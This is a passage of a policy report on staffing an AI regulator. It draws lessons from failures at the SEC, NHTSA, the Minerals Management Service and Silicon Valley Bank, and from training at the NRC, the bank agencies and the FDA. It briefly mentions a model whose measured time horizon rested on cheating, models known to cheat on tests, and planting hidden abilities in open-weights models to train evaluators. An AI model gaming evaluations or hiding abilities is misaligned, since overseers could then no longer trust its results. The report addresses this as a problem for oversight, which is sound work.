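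The approach is weakest when the plan itself is poor, because generalists can find out whether a developer followed its plan, but judging whether the plan was worth following takes technical experience. A developer could carry out every test in its framework on time, with signatures, and still get badly wrong results because it gave its models a twentieth of the tokens they needed. Canning inspectors can rely on settled knowledge about which temperatures kill which bacteria, but frontier AI has no such body of knowledge yet, and each developer writes much of its own standard.

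*Certified Safe* argues that a regulator could leave much of the testing to applicants, for instance by requiring automated evaluations from developers it has reason to trust. Then "only high-level supervisors", above all those who decide on approvals, would need rare technical expertise. Few frontier models would be under review at any one time, and academics could advise on particular cases. The regulator could also compare confidential results from all the companies, which no single company can do.

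An official who has read ten developers' reports on loss of control knows things that a researcher at a single developer doesn't, and generalists can gain this kind of experience. But *Certified Safe* also supplies the main evidence against its own suggestion. The aircraft certification service at America's Federal Aviation Administration employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, and the report says it is hard to imagine an agency reliably checking experiments on complex AI models without considerable technical expertise. It leaves open how serious the shortage of talent would be.

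The regulator also needs experts below the top level. At least some of the people who read the raw results must be able to recognise a bad test, because senior decision-makers see a summary. If the junior staff had accepted 11.3 hours as GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, the summary would have contained that one number and no mention of cheating, and the decision-maker would have had no reason to ask for the records. Leaving tests to the applicants makes this problem worse, since they gain from weak elicitation.

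The AI Office has done the opposite by putting Matthieu Delescluse, a career official, in charge of a mostly technical safety unit. *Certified Safe* implies that his post is the kind that most needs rare expertise. Collins's account of project managers gives more support to the Commission's choice, because it suggests that someone who has never built a model can learn to make sound decisions about one. But Delescluse would have to spend much of his time with the unit's specialists, and they would have to stay long enough to teach him.

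## What happened when regulators lacked technical staff

Official inquiries have examined whether three American regulators understood what they supervised. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, the road-safety agency had to borrow engineers to examine Toyota's electronics, and the Minerals Management Service oversaw the well that blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. All three inquiries found a lack of technical knowledge, but they also found other faults that might have caused the problems on their own. At Silicon Valley Bank, trained supervisors found many of the problems, but the bank still failed.

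### The SEC and Bernard Madoff

Madoff, a well-known New York stockbroker, ran a Ponzi scheme, paying investors "returns" out of other investors' money. By the time he confessed in December 2008, the SEC had received six substantial complaints about him, the earliest in 1992, and had carried out three examinations and two investigations related to his investment business. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the SEC's inspector general told the Senate that a competent examination at any time in those 16 years could have uncovered the fraud.

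Madoff claimed to use a "split-strike conversion", which involves buying a basket of large American stocks, buying options that limit the loss if prices fall, and paying for those options by selling others that give away part of the gain if prices rise. This is a real and fairly ordinary strategy, but its returns should partly follow the market, and Madoff reported steady profits whatever the market did.

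Complaints to the SEC explained why Bernard Madoff could not have made the options trades he claimed. Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst who had been warning the SEC since 2000, listed about 30 warning signs in one complaint and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". In 2004 SEC examiners found emails in which employees of another investment firm analyzed the supposed trades. The exchanges did not have enough volume for trades of that size, and the employees could not imagine who would take the other side in private deals.

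The people who received this evidence had little experience of trading. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* quotes the inspector general's finding that one examination team consisted entirely of lawyers, whose experience was mostly in general litigation. Examiners told him they had no training and called it "a trial by fire kind of job". According to Benefits Canada, the lawyer assigned to the enforcement investigation that followed Markopolos's complaint was a recent graduate who had been at the SEC for 19 months and had never led an investigation.

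Two SEC offices examined Madoff in 2004 and 2005, and both concentrated on front-running, in which a broker trades just ahead of a customer's large order to profit from the price movement. Madoff was not front-running, and the complaint that prompted the Washington examination had not mentioned it. Managers there chose that focus because it was the team's area of expertise, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009).

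The SEC needed to check with someone other than Madoff that his trades had taken place. It came close several times:

- In 1992 examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which keeps track of who holds American shares, but they got them from Madoff instead of from the company.
- In the Washington examination, staff drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for trading data. They never sent it, because they thought reviewing the data would take too long.
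- In the New York examination, an official asked the financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades for records of them. It replied that there had been no activity in the account. The official did not follow this up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply.
- In the enforcement investigation, staff asked whether Madoff had held options on a particular date, learned that he had not, and took no further steps.

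Markopolos told Congress that hardly anyone at the SEC could have followed his analysis, and that perhaps one of its 3,500 employees understood a split-strike conversion, according to *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress*, risk.net's account of the hearing. His estimate is a guess, and he had reason to be angry. Even if he was right, exposing the fraud took almost no mathematics. Someone had to know that real trades leave records with a third party, ask for those records, and realise that empty records meant the trades had not happened. This is still technical knowledge, though basic, and the SEC Office of Inspector General found that the examiners did not understand how Madoff's firm executed, cleared and settled trades.

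Other SEC staff knew what to look for. Managers acknowledged that the staff who examined investment advisers would have checked Madoff's returns and verified who held the assets, but nobody asked them for help. The New York office delayed its examination considerably to wait for one examiner who supposedly understood options, and didn't try to borrow someone from another office. Hiring more experts would have helped little if managers had kept assigning people this way.

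Supervision and coordination were poor too. Both teams worked for long periods without a branch chief, the manager who should have directed them daily. Neither office knew about the other's examination until Madoff told one of them. Senior staff dismissed junior staff's concerns, according to Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*. The head of examinations also pointed out that the SEC had few examiners for the number of firms it oversaw, but reading a reply that says "no activity" takes very little staff time. As Senator Richard Shelby objected in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure to Identify* (2010), the agency had not used the information and resources it already had.

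Corruption does not seem to explain the failure. Kotz found no evidence that personal connections to the Madoff family had influenced the examinations, or that senior officials had interfered. He also found that several private firms, which had no power to demand documents, had looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest. This suggests that knowledge made a difference, although those firms were protecting their own money, and many other professionals did invest with Madoff.

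The examinations also did harm. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and its failure to find anything reassured them. An AI developer could likewise cite a regulator's evaluation that found no problems as evidence that its model is safe.

### NHTSA and Toyota's electronics

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lacked expertise in a different way, and it may not have missed anything. In 2009 and 2010 it faced a wave of reports of unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. It identified two mechanical causes: accelerator pedals that stuck and pedals that got trapped, for instance under a floor mat. Many people also suspected the electronics.

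In older cars, a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, which controls how much air reaches the engine. In the Toyotas, sensors measured the pedal's position and a computer set how far the throttle opened. An investigator can examine a worn cable after a crash, but a software fault may leave no physical trace.

Critics in Congress claimed in early 2010 that NHTSA had no electrical or software engineers. That may have been an exaggeration, and a reliable count does not seem to be public. NHTSA turned to NASA, whose engineers have long experience with electronics that must not fail, for a study that Congress had requested, according to Automotive Fleet.

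In February 2011, NASA's engineers reported finding no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. But they wrote in their technical report, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, that the system was too complex for any realistic amount of testing to prove it could not cause such an acceleration, so the lack of proof that it had done so did not clear it.

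Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary and a former congressman, claimed more than NASA's engineers had found. He announced, "The verdict is in," and said there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." The engineers had looked for such a cause without finding one, which didn't prove that none existed. Someone who trusts a weak model evaluation might make the same mistake. The government got good evidence by borrowing NASA's engineers, but it still needed someone who would describe that evidence accurately.

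Not all outsiders accepted the conclusion. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that had long criticised NHTSA, complained that the agency had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how it and NASA had reached their findings. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after a software expert who had studied the source code testified that faults in it could open the throttle. The verdict shows that the engineering question stayed open longer than LaHood suggested, although a jury's verdict doesn't settle such questions.

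NHTSA also asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to review how it oversaw vehicle electronics. The Transportation Research Board's *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012) concluded that NHTSA was justified in closing its Toyota investigations, but criticised the agency for being unable to answer the public's doubts convincingly. According to Claims Journal (2012), the committee thought NHTSA would have to learn how manufacturers design safety and security into electronics, and how to investigate faults that leave no trace.

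The committee said it was unrealistic for NHTSA to employ people with all the specialised knowledge the field required, because the technology kept changing. It recommended a standing panel of outside experts in software, electronics and related subjects, and a review of the skills NHTSA's own defect investigators would need. The agency would keep enough knowledge to recognise a problem and question the answers it received, and would get the rest from outside.

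Years later NHTSA was still asking for the ability to recruit technical experts quickly and at higher pay, according to E&E News. David Strickland, who had led the agency and then gone to work for the self-driving car industry, doubted that its staff could analyse 3 million lines of code. But in a 2016 report cited by E&E News, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found NHTSA's investigators "tentative" with carmakers. Better engineers might be bolder because they would be more confident in their findings, but they might equally well find a defect and hesitate to press the manufacturer about it.

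### The Minerals Management Service and Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, regulated the safety of offshore drilling and also collected the government's revenue from it. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 people. The department abolished MMS in June. The presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill published its findings the following January in *Deep Water* (2011).

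MMS had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. They learned mostly on the job and did not have to pass a qualifying exam. In a survey the commission cites, almost half doubted they had received enough training. Some relied on company employees to explain the equipment they were inspecting. The government had trouble recruiting people who already knew the technology because it could not match what oil companies paid experienced engineers. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said at a hearing that regulators had "failed utterly to keep abreast" of deepwater technology, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010).

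For example, four days before the explosion, BP asked MMS for permission to set a cement plug about 3,300 feet below the sea floor when it temporarily closed the well. MMS rules normally allowed no more than 1,000 feet but made exceptions for methods that were at least as safe. The extra depth mattered because BP planned to replace the heavy drilling mud above the plug's position with seawater before setting the plug. The mud's weight helped hold down the oil and gas, so until the plug was in place, the well would rely more on the cement at its bottom.

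An MMS official approved the request in less than 90 minutes, after BP persuaded him that it needed the extra depth to install another piece of equipment. The commission could not tell what, if anything, he did to check that the procedure was as safe as the usual one. He had the application and could have refused it, but he seems to have lacked the training, or a procedure, that would have prompted him to ask how the change would affect the pressure in the well.

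Better officials would not have caught everything, because MMS's rules covered too little. Before the blowout at Macondo, the crew ran a negative-pressure test, in which they reduce the pressure inside the well and watch whether anything flows in. They misread the result and thought the cement was holding. MMS did not require this test and had no detailed requirements for testing the cement, so an excellent inspector could have completed its checklist without checking what mattered most. But an agency with more engineers who understood deepwater wells might have written a better checklist.

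The commission also blamed the industry, members of Congress and several administrations, which it concluded had resisted or failed to support stricter rules and the money to enforce them. MMS also had a financial reason to regulate lightly, because more drilling meant more revenue. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission as writing that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation.

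Of the three inquiries, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of expertise. The commission concluded that even if MMS had had enough money and political support to write good regulations, it would still have lacked people with the knowledge to enforce them. This is a judgment that can't be tested, but the 90-minute approval supports it, because in that case a rule did exist and the official applied it badly.

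The commission's recommendations included building in-house government expertise to oversee the containment of a blowout and charging drilling companies fees to pay for their regulators, according to PI Process Instrumentation's *Oil spill commission calls for urgent overhaul of offshore drilling practices*.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. When it announced a loss on selling some of them in March 2023, depositors, most of whom held more than the government insured, withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed.

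Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, were professional bank examiners with formal training, and they were dealing with a familiar problem, a bank losing money on bonds when interest rates rise. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks, according to News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*. The Federal Reserve had started work on an enforcement action in August 2022 but had not finished it when the bank collapsed.

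In an April review of its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that when supervisors identified weaknesses, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. It also blamed the lighter rules for medium-sized banks that followed a 2018 law, and a change in supervisory policy that had made examiners less assertive.

The review also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew larger and more complex, so their training did not guarantee a correct overall judgment. But they knew enough to raise dozens of objections, and more knowledge would not have made any of those objections binding.

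The review deserves some suspicion because the Federal Reserve was judging itself. Its writers had not supervised the bank, but Michael Barr, the official in charge of supervision, oversaw them. *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley*, from the think tank American Action Forum, disputes the review's emphasis on the 2018 law and points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises. That dispute is mostly about why supervision weakened and the bank became fragile, and it does not affect the 31 open findings.

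The AI Office could fail in the same way if no one decides when talks with a developer have gone on long enough. Its specialists might find serious gaps in the developer's safeguards and record them all, while managers continued a "structured dialogue" with the company for months.

### How much expertise explains

In none of the four cases was expertise the only thing that mattered:

| Case | Technical knowledge | Number of staff | Incentives and politics | Coordination and follow-up |
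|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff | Missing from the teams, available elsewhere in the SEC | Few examiners for many firms, but the decisive checks were quick | No improper influence found | Two offices worked separately, and nobody pursued the replies |
| Toyota | Too little in-house, so NASA supplied it | No reliable count of the relevant engineers | Strong public pressure for an answer | The borrowed experts delivered, but LaHood overstated their result |
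| Deepwater Horizon | Missing among inspectors and in permit decisions | About 55 inspectors for 3,000 facilities | Revenue from drilling, and resistance to stricter rules | A quick approval with no sign of a real check |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Mostly present, with some misjudgment | Not among the review's four main findings | Lighter rules and less assertive supervision | Slow to turn findings into action |

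To separate these causes, we can imagine adding a good specialist to each team and changing nothing else. A specialist on the Madoff teams would probably have asked for the clearing records and understood the reply, though a supervisor could still have told them to drop the inquiry. At NHTSA, a few software engineers could have questioned Toyota sooner and explained NASA's results better, but the agency would probably have reached the same conclusion. An experienced well engineer might have held up BP's permit, but could have done much less about the missing rules or the thousands of other facilities. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors had already made 31 findings, so another would have made little difference.

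A regulator can have expertise and still fail. The supervision of Silicon Valley Bank comes close to being a clear example. In the Madoff case, the regulator employed the right experts but failed because it did not use them.

It is harder to show that no regulator can do without expertise. NHTSA managed with borrowed engineers, so a regulator does not need every kind of specialist on its payroll. The cases better support the narrower claim that each important decision needs someone involved who knows what evidence would settle the matter, can recognise it, and has the standing to insist on getting it. The Madoff teams had the "no activity" reply, and the MMS official had BP's application. Both agencies had the legal power to ask for more.

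A determined generalist could learn some of this. An auditor or a detective, for example, would think to ask a third party to confirm a company's claims. Learning to judge the pressure in a deepwater well, or the code that controls a throttle, takes much longer. Supervising AI involves both kinds of task.

All four cases also come from a biased sample, because governments hold inquiries after disasters and scandals but seldom after quiet years. Suppose a country has 100 regulators, 70 of which lack specialists, and one in ten suffers a disaster with or without specialists. Inquiries would then find that seven of the ten regulators that had disasters lacked specialists, even though specialists made no difference. Those seven cases would look like strong evidence only because the inquiries left out the 63 regulators that lacked specialists and had no disaster.

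Hindsight adds to the bias. An investigator who knows that a well exploded will look for untrained inspectors and find them, but the same inspectors also visited rigs that never exploded. The consultants who reconstructed Madoff's trades for the inspector general already knew that he was a fraud. Inquiries may also favour causes that lead to practical recommendations, and it is easier to recommend training staff than making supervisors braver.

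Evidence about particular decisions suffers less from this problem than counts of disasters do. The MMS official asked whether the deeper plug was as safe as the usual one, and an engineer could have seen that day that BP's explanation didn't answer the question. The emails about Madoff's options trades were written years before he confessed, when their writers had no inquiry findings to guide them. These details make it likely that specialist knowledge would have helped in both cases, but they don't show how often regulators without specialists do the job adequately.

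## How other agencies trained generalists and built technical teams

Nobody had taught the SEC's lawyers or the Minerals Management Service's inspectors to do the checks that mattered. Other agencies have taught this kind of work for decades, though rarely to people who know nothing about the industry. The American nuclear and banking regulators train most of their own inspectors, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses fees from drug companies to hire scientists, and the SEC brought in specialists after the Madoff fraud. The European Commission has already built a technical team to supervise large online platforms.

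### Nuclear inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, publishes detailed training rules. For a trainee post it advertised in 2026, the NRC required an engineering degree or an equivalent, such as registration as a professional engineer, and preferred applicants who had recently worked in nuclear power. The NRC says some of its resident inspectors served in the Navy's nuclear programme, some worked in the industry and others came straight from college, mostly with degrees in engineering or science. Resident inspectors also seem to bring less experience than they once did. In an older analysis, the NRC found that their median relevant experience outside the agency had dropped from 10.4 years to 4.0.

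Under the NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025), most trainees go through four steps and have 24 months to finish:

1. They learn the basics of the agency, the inspector's role and the technology. Once their supervisor certifies them, they can do limited inspections under close supervision.
2. They learn general inspection skills, through private study, classes and work alongside experienced colleagues.
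3. They train in one speciality, such as reactor operations, fire protection or cybersecurity.
4. They appear before a board of at least three people, including a manager, who question them for about two hours.

Throughout, the trainee keeps a "qualification journal" in which experienced staff sign off each task. Courses end in written exams with a usual pass mark of 70%, so the board doesn't have to test facts again. Under the rules, the board should ask few technical questions and use realistic scenarios to find out whether the trainee can turn knowledge into the right action. The trainee's supervisor cannot chair the board. The board can recommend more training or, in bad cases, that the trainee not get a second chance.

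The rules give people credit for what they already know, and managers can let them take an exam instead of a course. But technical experts who haven't qualified as inspectors may support an inspection only under the guidance of someone who has. Under the same rule at an AI regulator, a researcher from a frontier company would work under the guidance of an official who had qualified in gathering evidence and dealing with a regulated firm. The researcher would still judge the model, and the official would be responsible for the inspection.

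Since 1978 the NRC has also stationed "resident inspectors" at the plants, at least two at each and about 150 in all. The program followed a pilot from 1974 to 1976, as Lochbaum (2014) recounts in *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Residents visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and talk to employees about safety. They see the plant on ordinary days as well as when its managers expect a visit.

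Resident inspectors have had their own training route since June 2025. The NRC's *General Overview of the C-17 Resident Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2025) divides it into three phases. In the first, which takes a few weeks, they learn to move around a plant safely and recognise a complaint they must report. The second takes several months, and at the end their manager watches them on site and decides whether they are ready to work there. In the third, they do a resident's daily work while a senior inspector teaches them the harder parts. They finish with a practical test, carrying out selected tasks under pressure in a simulated setting.

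Agency staff told the commissioners that trainees in the pilot of this route reached the basic level one to two months faster and were by then "as capable" as traditional inspectors at full qualification (NRC, *Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Briefing*, 2025). Their slides give no data for this, and the people who ran the pilot had an interest in its success. Practising real tasks could plausibly work better than attending courses, but the staff's claim needs to be tested with a comparison that outsiders can check.

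The NRC's training centre dates from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, after which investigators recommended better technical training for the agency's staff. In 1980 the NRC moved its courses to Chattanooga, Tennessee, near the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company whose control-room simulators it paid to use. Simulators let trainees practise handling accidents that they could not stage at a working plant. The NRC later bought four simulators of its own, one for each manufacturer's reactor design.

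In fiscal year 2005 the centre cost about $7.6 million and had the equivalent of 29 full-time staff, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. NRC's Technical Training Center* (2007). It held 160 course sessions for 2,220 students, or about $3,400 per student on each course. Prices have risen since, and the figure excludes trainees' salaries, which are probably the largest cost of a two-year qualification.

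Former students were generally pleased with the centre, but its paperwork was poor. Seven of its nine policies were drafts, six of them more than ten years old. Each instructor updated course materials differently, so a substitute might teach from an old version. Reactor designs had changed little in those years, so the same habits would cause an AI regulator much more trouble.

The agency also hasn't always kept track of who is qualified. For its *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025), the NRC's inspector general sought records for 148 people whose posts required a qualification. The auditors eventually got records for 100. Managers said another 41 people were still in training, and could produce nothing for the remaining seven. The auditors chose high-risk posts, so these shares don't describe the whole agency. In 2023, the inspector general had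 also found resident inspectors in one region checking stores of spent fuel without the proper qualification.

Even with a good training programme, the NRC also struggles to find enough people willing to train as inspectors. Seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, although that was better than in earlier years (Aird, 2026, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*). To protect inspectors' independence, the NRC used to move them to another plant after seven years at most. It raised the limit to ten years because it could not fill the posts (NRC, 2025, *Staff Requirements*).

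### Bank examiners

Three federal agencies examine American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). All three recruit many examiners straight from university, usually with some accounting, finance or economics. Few of these recruits have worked in a bank, so they are closer to generalists than the NRC's engineers are.

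New bank examiners alternate between classes and real examinations. They might begin by checking a small bank's earnings or cash and then move to reading its loan files, while a senior examiner reviews their conclusions. Later they lead an examination under supervision. Finally they take a commissioning test, which at the OCC is the Uniform Commission Examination. Those who pass can lead examinations on their own. The process usually takes three to five years.

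Trainees learn from detailed manuals and a common rating system, CAMELS, which scores a bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also get plenty of practice, because the country has more than 4,000 banks and the law requires an on-site examination of each one every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks in good condition. A trainee can therefore see dozens of mostly healthy banks before leading the examination of a difficult one.

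The bank failures of 2023 are a rough test of how well examiners were trained. The Government Accountability Office found that supervisors had noticed problems at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, a New York bank that failed two days later, but did not escalate them in time, according to regreport.info's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks in '23 may rest* (2024). The two failures cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion. The examiners' training seems to have worked better than their agencies' enforcement.

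The long apprenticeship also makes examiners hard to replace. Departures and withdrawn job offers have left the FDIC with fewer qualified examiners while the work of overseeing banks' technology partners is growing, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Examiner Shortage Looms Amid Changing Risk Landscape*. An agency that stops hiring for a year will be short of commissioned examiners several years later, even if it has the budget to hire by then.

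### Drug reviewers and the fees that pay for them

The FDA, which decides whether a new medicine can be sold in the United States, hires scientists and teaches them to regulate. A review team usually includes a physician, a pharmacologist, a chemist and a statistician, who each write a separate assessment of the company's application. The statistician can rerun the analysis on data from individual patients, so the agency doesn't have to rely on the company's summary. New reviewers learn mostly from senior ones in the same discipline.

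By the late 1980s the FDA had too few of these people, and companies and patients complained that reviews took more than two years. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge the companies fees. The fee for a full application was $100,000 in the first year and is more than $4 million today. In return the agency committed to deadlines for most reviews, and it renegotiates those deadlines with the industry every five years. It may collect the fees only while Congress keeps up its own funding for drug reviews, so the fees add to that funding instead of replacing it.

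Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that the staff reviewing new drugs had grown from about 1,300 full-time equivalents in 1993 to about 2,300 in 2001, while the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from about 27 months to about 19. In 2003 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues concluded in Health Affairs that reviews had sped up because there were more reviewers, and that the source of the funding made little difference. If so, taxpayer funding could have produced the same improvement, but Congress had not provided it.

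The deadlines may have made drug approvals less safe. In 2008 Carpenter and two other researchers reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA economists disputed their data. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons barely changed, from a little over 3% in the eight years before the act to about 3.5% in the eight years after. Even if Carpenter was right, the deadlines caused the problem, and a regulator could charge fees without them.

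Fees look affordable for frontier AI developers, which are few but have large revenues. Forty staff at, say, 150,000 euros each a year would cost 6 million euros, or 600,000 euros for each of ten developers. How much influence the developers would expect in return is harder to judge. A fee formula fixed in law would give them less influence than the FDA's system, in which the industry helps negotiate both the fees and the targets.

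### The SEC after Madoff

Robert Khuzami, who became the SEC's head of enforcement in 2009, set up five specialist units for asset management, market abuse, complex financial products, foreign bribery and municipal bonds. Lawyers still ran most investigations, but they worked on one subject long enough to learn it, and the units hired people from the industry to help them. The SEC also created a division of economists and other quantitative staff, and a central office to sort tips from the public.

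Staff in the asset management unit worked with their quantitative colleagues to build software that looked for investment funds whose returns did not fit their stated strategy, for example because they were too good or too steady. Madoff's returns were a clear example. Investigators used the results to decide whose records to request, not as proof of fraud. By the end of 2011, this search had led to fraud charges against several fund managers.

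The agency also reduced its need for expertise by changing the rules. From 2010, it required many investment advisers who control their clients' money to submit to surprise checks by independent accountants. The simplest failure in the Madoff case was that nobody had confirmed the assets with a third party. These checks addressed that failure without requiring every examiner to understand options.

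It is hard to measure how much the specialist units achieved. The SEC brought 735 enforcement actions in the 2011 fiscal year, against 664 in 2009, but such totals count a late filing of accounts the same as a large fraud. The reforms also came just after a financial crisis, when there was more misconduct to find. The reforms do show that a legal agency can add technical staff within two years, if it includes them in investigations instead of isolating them in a research department.

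### The Commission's platform team

The team most similar to the AI Office is in the same Commission department and enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal content and other harms on online platforms. Like the AI Act, this law makes very large companies assess their own risks and lets the Commission demand documents, inspect systems and impose fines. The Commission had to build the team while the law was coming into force, and the team grew to well over a hundred people.

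The Commission opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville in April 2023 to provide technical help, with a planned staff of about 30. The centre belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, which had employed researchers for decades and could offer them colleagues, laboratories and a research career. Its data scientists, engineers and social scientists study how platforms recommend content, and help the enforcement team with inspections and technical evidence. The case handlers stay in Brussels and decide how to act on that evidence.

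The first cases suggest that the legal side moved fastest. In August 2024, the Commission made TikTok's promise to withdraw a rewards scheme from the EU binding, 105 days after opening proceedings. It issued its first fine, 120 million euros against X, in December 2025, two years after that investigation began. The breaches concerned misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers seeking data. A careful lawyer can understand all three, but the harder part of the case, on how X dealt with illegal content and manipulation, was still open.

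It is hard to tell from outside how much the Seville centre contributed to any of this, but its existence shows that the Commission can have scientists in one place work on the same cases as lawyers in another. The AI Office has instead chosen to mix them in the same units, which should make it easier for them to learn from each other.

The Digital Services Act also gives the Commission a way to pay for such staff, an annual fee of up to 0.05% of a platform company's worldwide net income. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act, but the court left the decisions in force while the Commission corrected this. The AI Act as adopted has no such fee for developers of general-purpose models. If legislators add one, the ruling shows that the calculation method must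 be set in the right kind of legal act.

### What carries over to frontier AI

| Regulator | Typical recruit | Time to full responsibility | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Engineer, often with some nuclear experience | Up to 24 months | Board interview or simulated practical |
| Banking agencies | Graduate with accounting or finance | Three to five years | Commissioning test |
| FDA | Doctor, pharmacologist, chemist or statistician | Varies by discipline | None comparable, seniors check each review |
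| SEC specialist units | Lawyer, plus experts from industry | No set period | None |
| Centre for Algorithmic Transparency | Data scientist, engineer or social scientist | No set period | None |

None of these agencies shows that a lawyer or legislative aide can learn to do the most technical work. The NRC hires engineers and the FDA hires doctors. The SEC did start with lawyers, but it hired specialists to work beside them. The bank examiners come closest to a success for generalists, but finance graduates have already studied much of what a bank does. For an AI regulator, the equivalent recruits would be computer scientists, statisticians and security testers who have never worked on frontier models. They are much more common than people who have, and the evidence on training is strongest for them.

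Generalists can still qualify for other parts of the job. The NRC illustrated its new staff database with what look like invented profiles. One describes a person with degrees in political science and public policy who has qualified to manage licensing projects. An AI regulator could set separate requirements for people who review safety frameworks, lead investigations or run evaluations, so that nobody mistakes one qualification for another.

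Where training worked, the trainees had written material to learn from. Bank examiners have manuals on how to judge a loan, and NRC trainees have courses on each type of reactor. Frontier AI has no settled body of knowledge yet, but the AI Office could start its own manual from its cases, recording which questions exposed a weak test and which answers turned out to be misleading. After a few years the manual could be more useful than a textbook, because the office sees confidential reports from every developer.

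Trainees also need experienced colleagues, and a new regulator has few. Suppose 20 of the contract agents planned for 2027 join the AI Office's safety unit, which had about 37 staff in August 2026, and each takes up one day a week of a colleague's time. The training would take the equivalent of four full-time staff, more than a tenth of the existing unit, and would fall on the specialists the office most needs for evaluations. Hiring in small groups would spread this work over time. The office could also buy training from outside until it has built up its own expertise, as the NRC planned in 2007 to do for new reactor designs.

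The hardest condition to reproduce is repeated access. Resident inspectors are at their plant every day, and bank examiners return to each bank every year or so. The AI Office mostly learns about a developer from documents, and it can demand access to a model only for particular purposes. It also has no small, healthy frontier developers to practise on. Even the NRC is reducing its contact with plants. In March 2026 it voted for changes that, together with others, cut its routine inspection hours by 38%, citing the industry's improved performance. It has also ordered refresher training for all regional inspectors, and the cut in inspection hours may increase their need for it.

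But a trainee AI evaluator has one advantage over a trainee nuclear inspector. Companies such as DeepSeek publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run and test the models without asking permission. These models can serve as simulators. An instructor could train a hidden ability into one, or choose a model known to cheat on tests, and see whether the trainee finds the problem. Unlike a written exam, this would test whether someone can elicit an ability without knowing it is there.

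### Two years of training in a fast-moving field

Time is the remaining condition, and frontier AI seems to allow very little of it. If a measure of ability doubles every *d* months, it grows over *T* months by a factor of

2^(T/d)

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that METR's time horizon at 80% success doubles every 4.2 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. At a doubling every four months, the horizon would double six times during the NRC's 24 months of training, a 64-fold increase. Someone who started training when the best models could do one-hour tasks would qualify when the best ones could do 64-hour tasks, more than a week and a half of full-time work.

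The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. Over two years, a doubling time of 4.2 months gives a factor of about 52, while seven months, roughly the pace from 2019 to 2025, gives only about 11. Over a bank examiner's four years, a doubling every four months would give a factor of 4,096, but extending a trend that far is risky, and the figure is not a reliable forecast of what models will be able to do in 2030.

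Even the factor of 64 exaggerates the difficulty, because officials supervising a model that can do tasks 64 times as long do not have 64 times as much to learn. Much of their training would concern statistics, computer security, auditing and investigation, which change slowly. For example, a confidence interval means the same for next year's model as for this year's, and asking a third party to confirm a company's claims remains useful.

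Suppose a quarter of the syllabus deals with particular models and loses half its value every six months, while the rest loses half its value every ten years. After two years, the trainee's knowledge from the first day would still be worth about

0.25 × 1/16 + 0.75 × 0.87 ≈ 0.67

or two thirds of its original value. If the proportions were reversed, barely a quarter would be left. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a regulator should teach methods in its long courses and leave the latest models to short ones.

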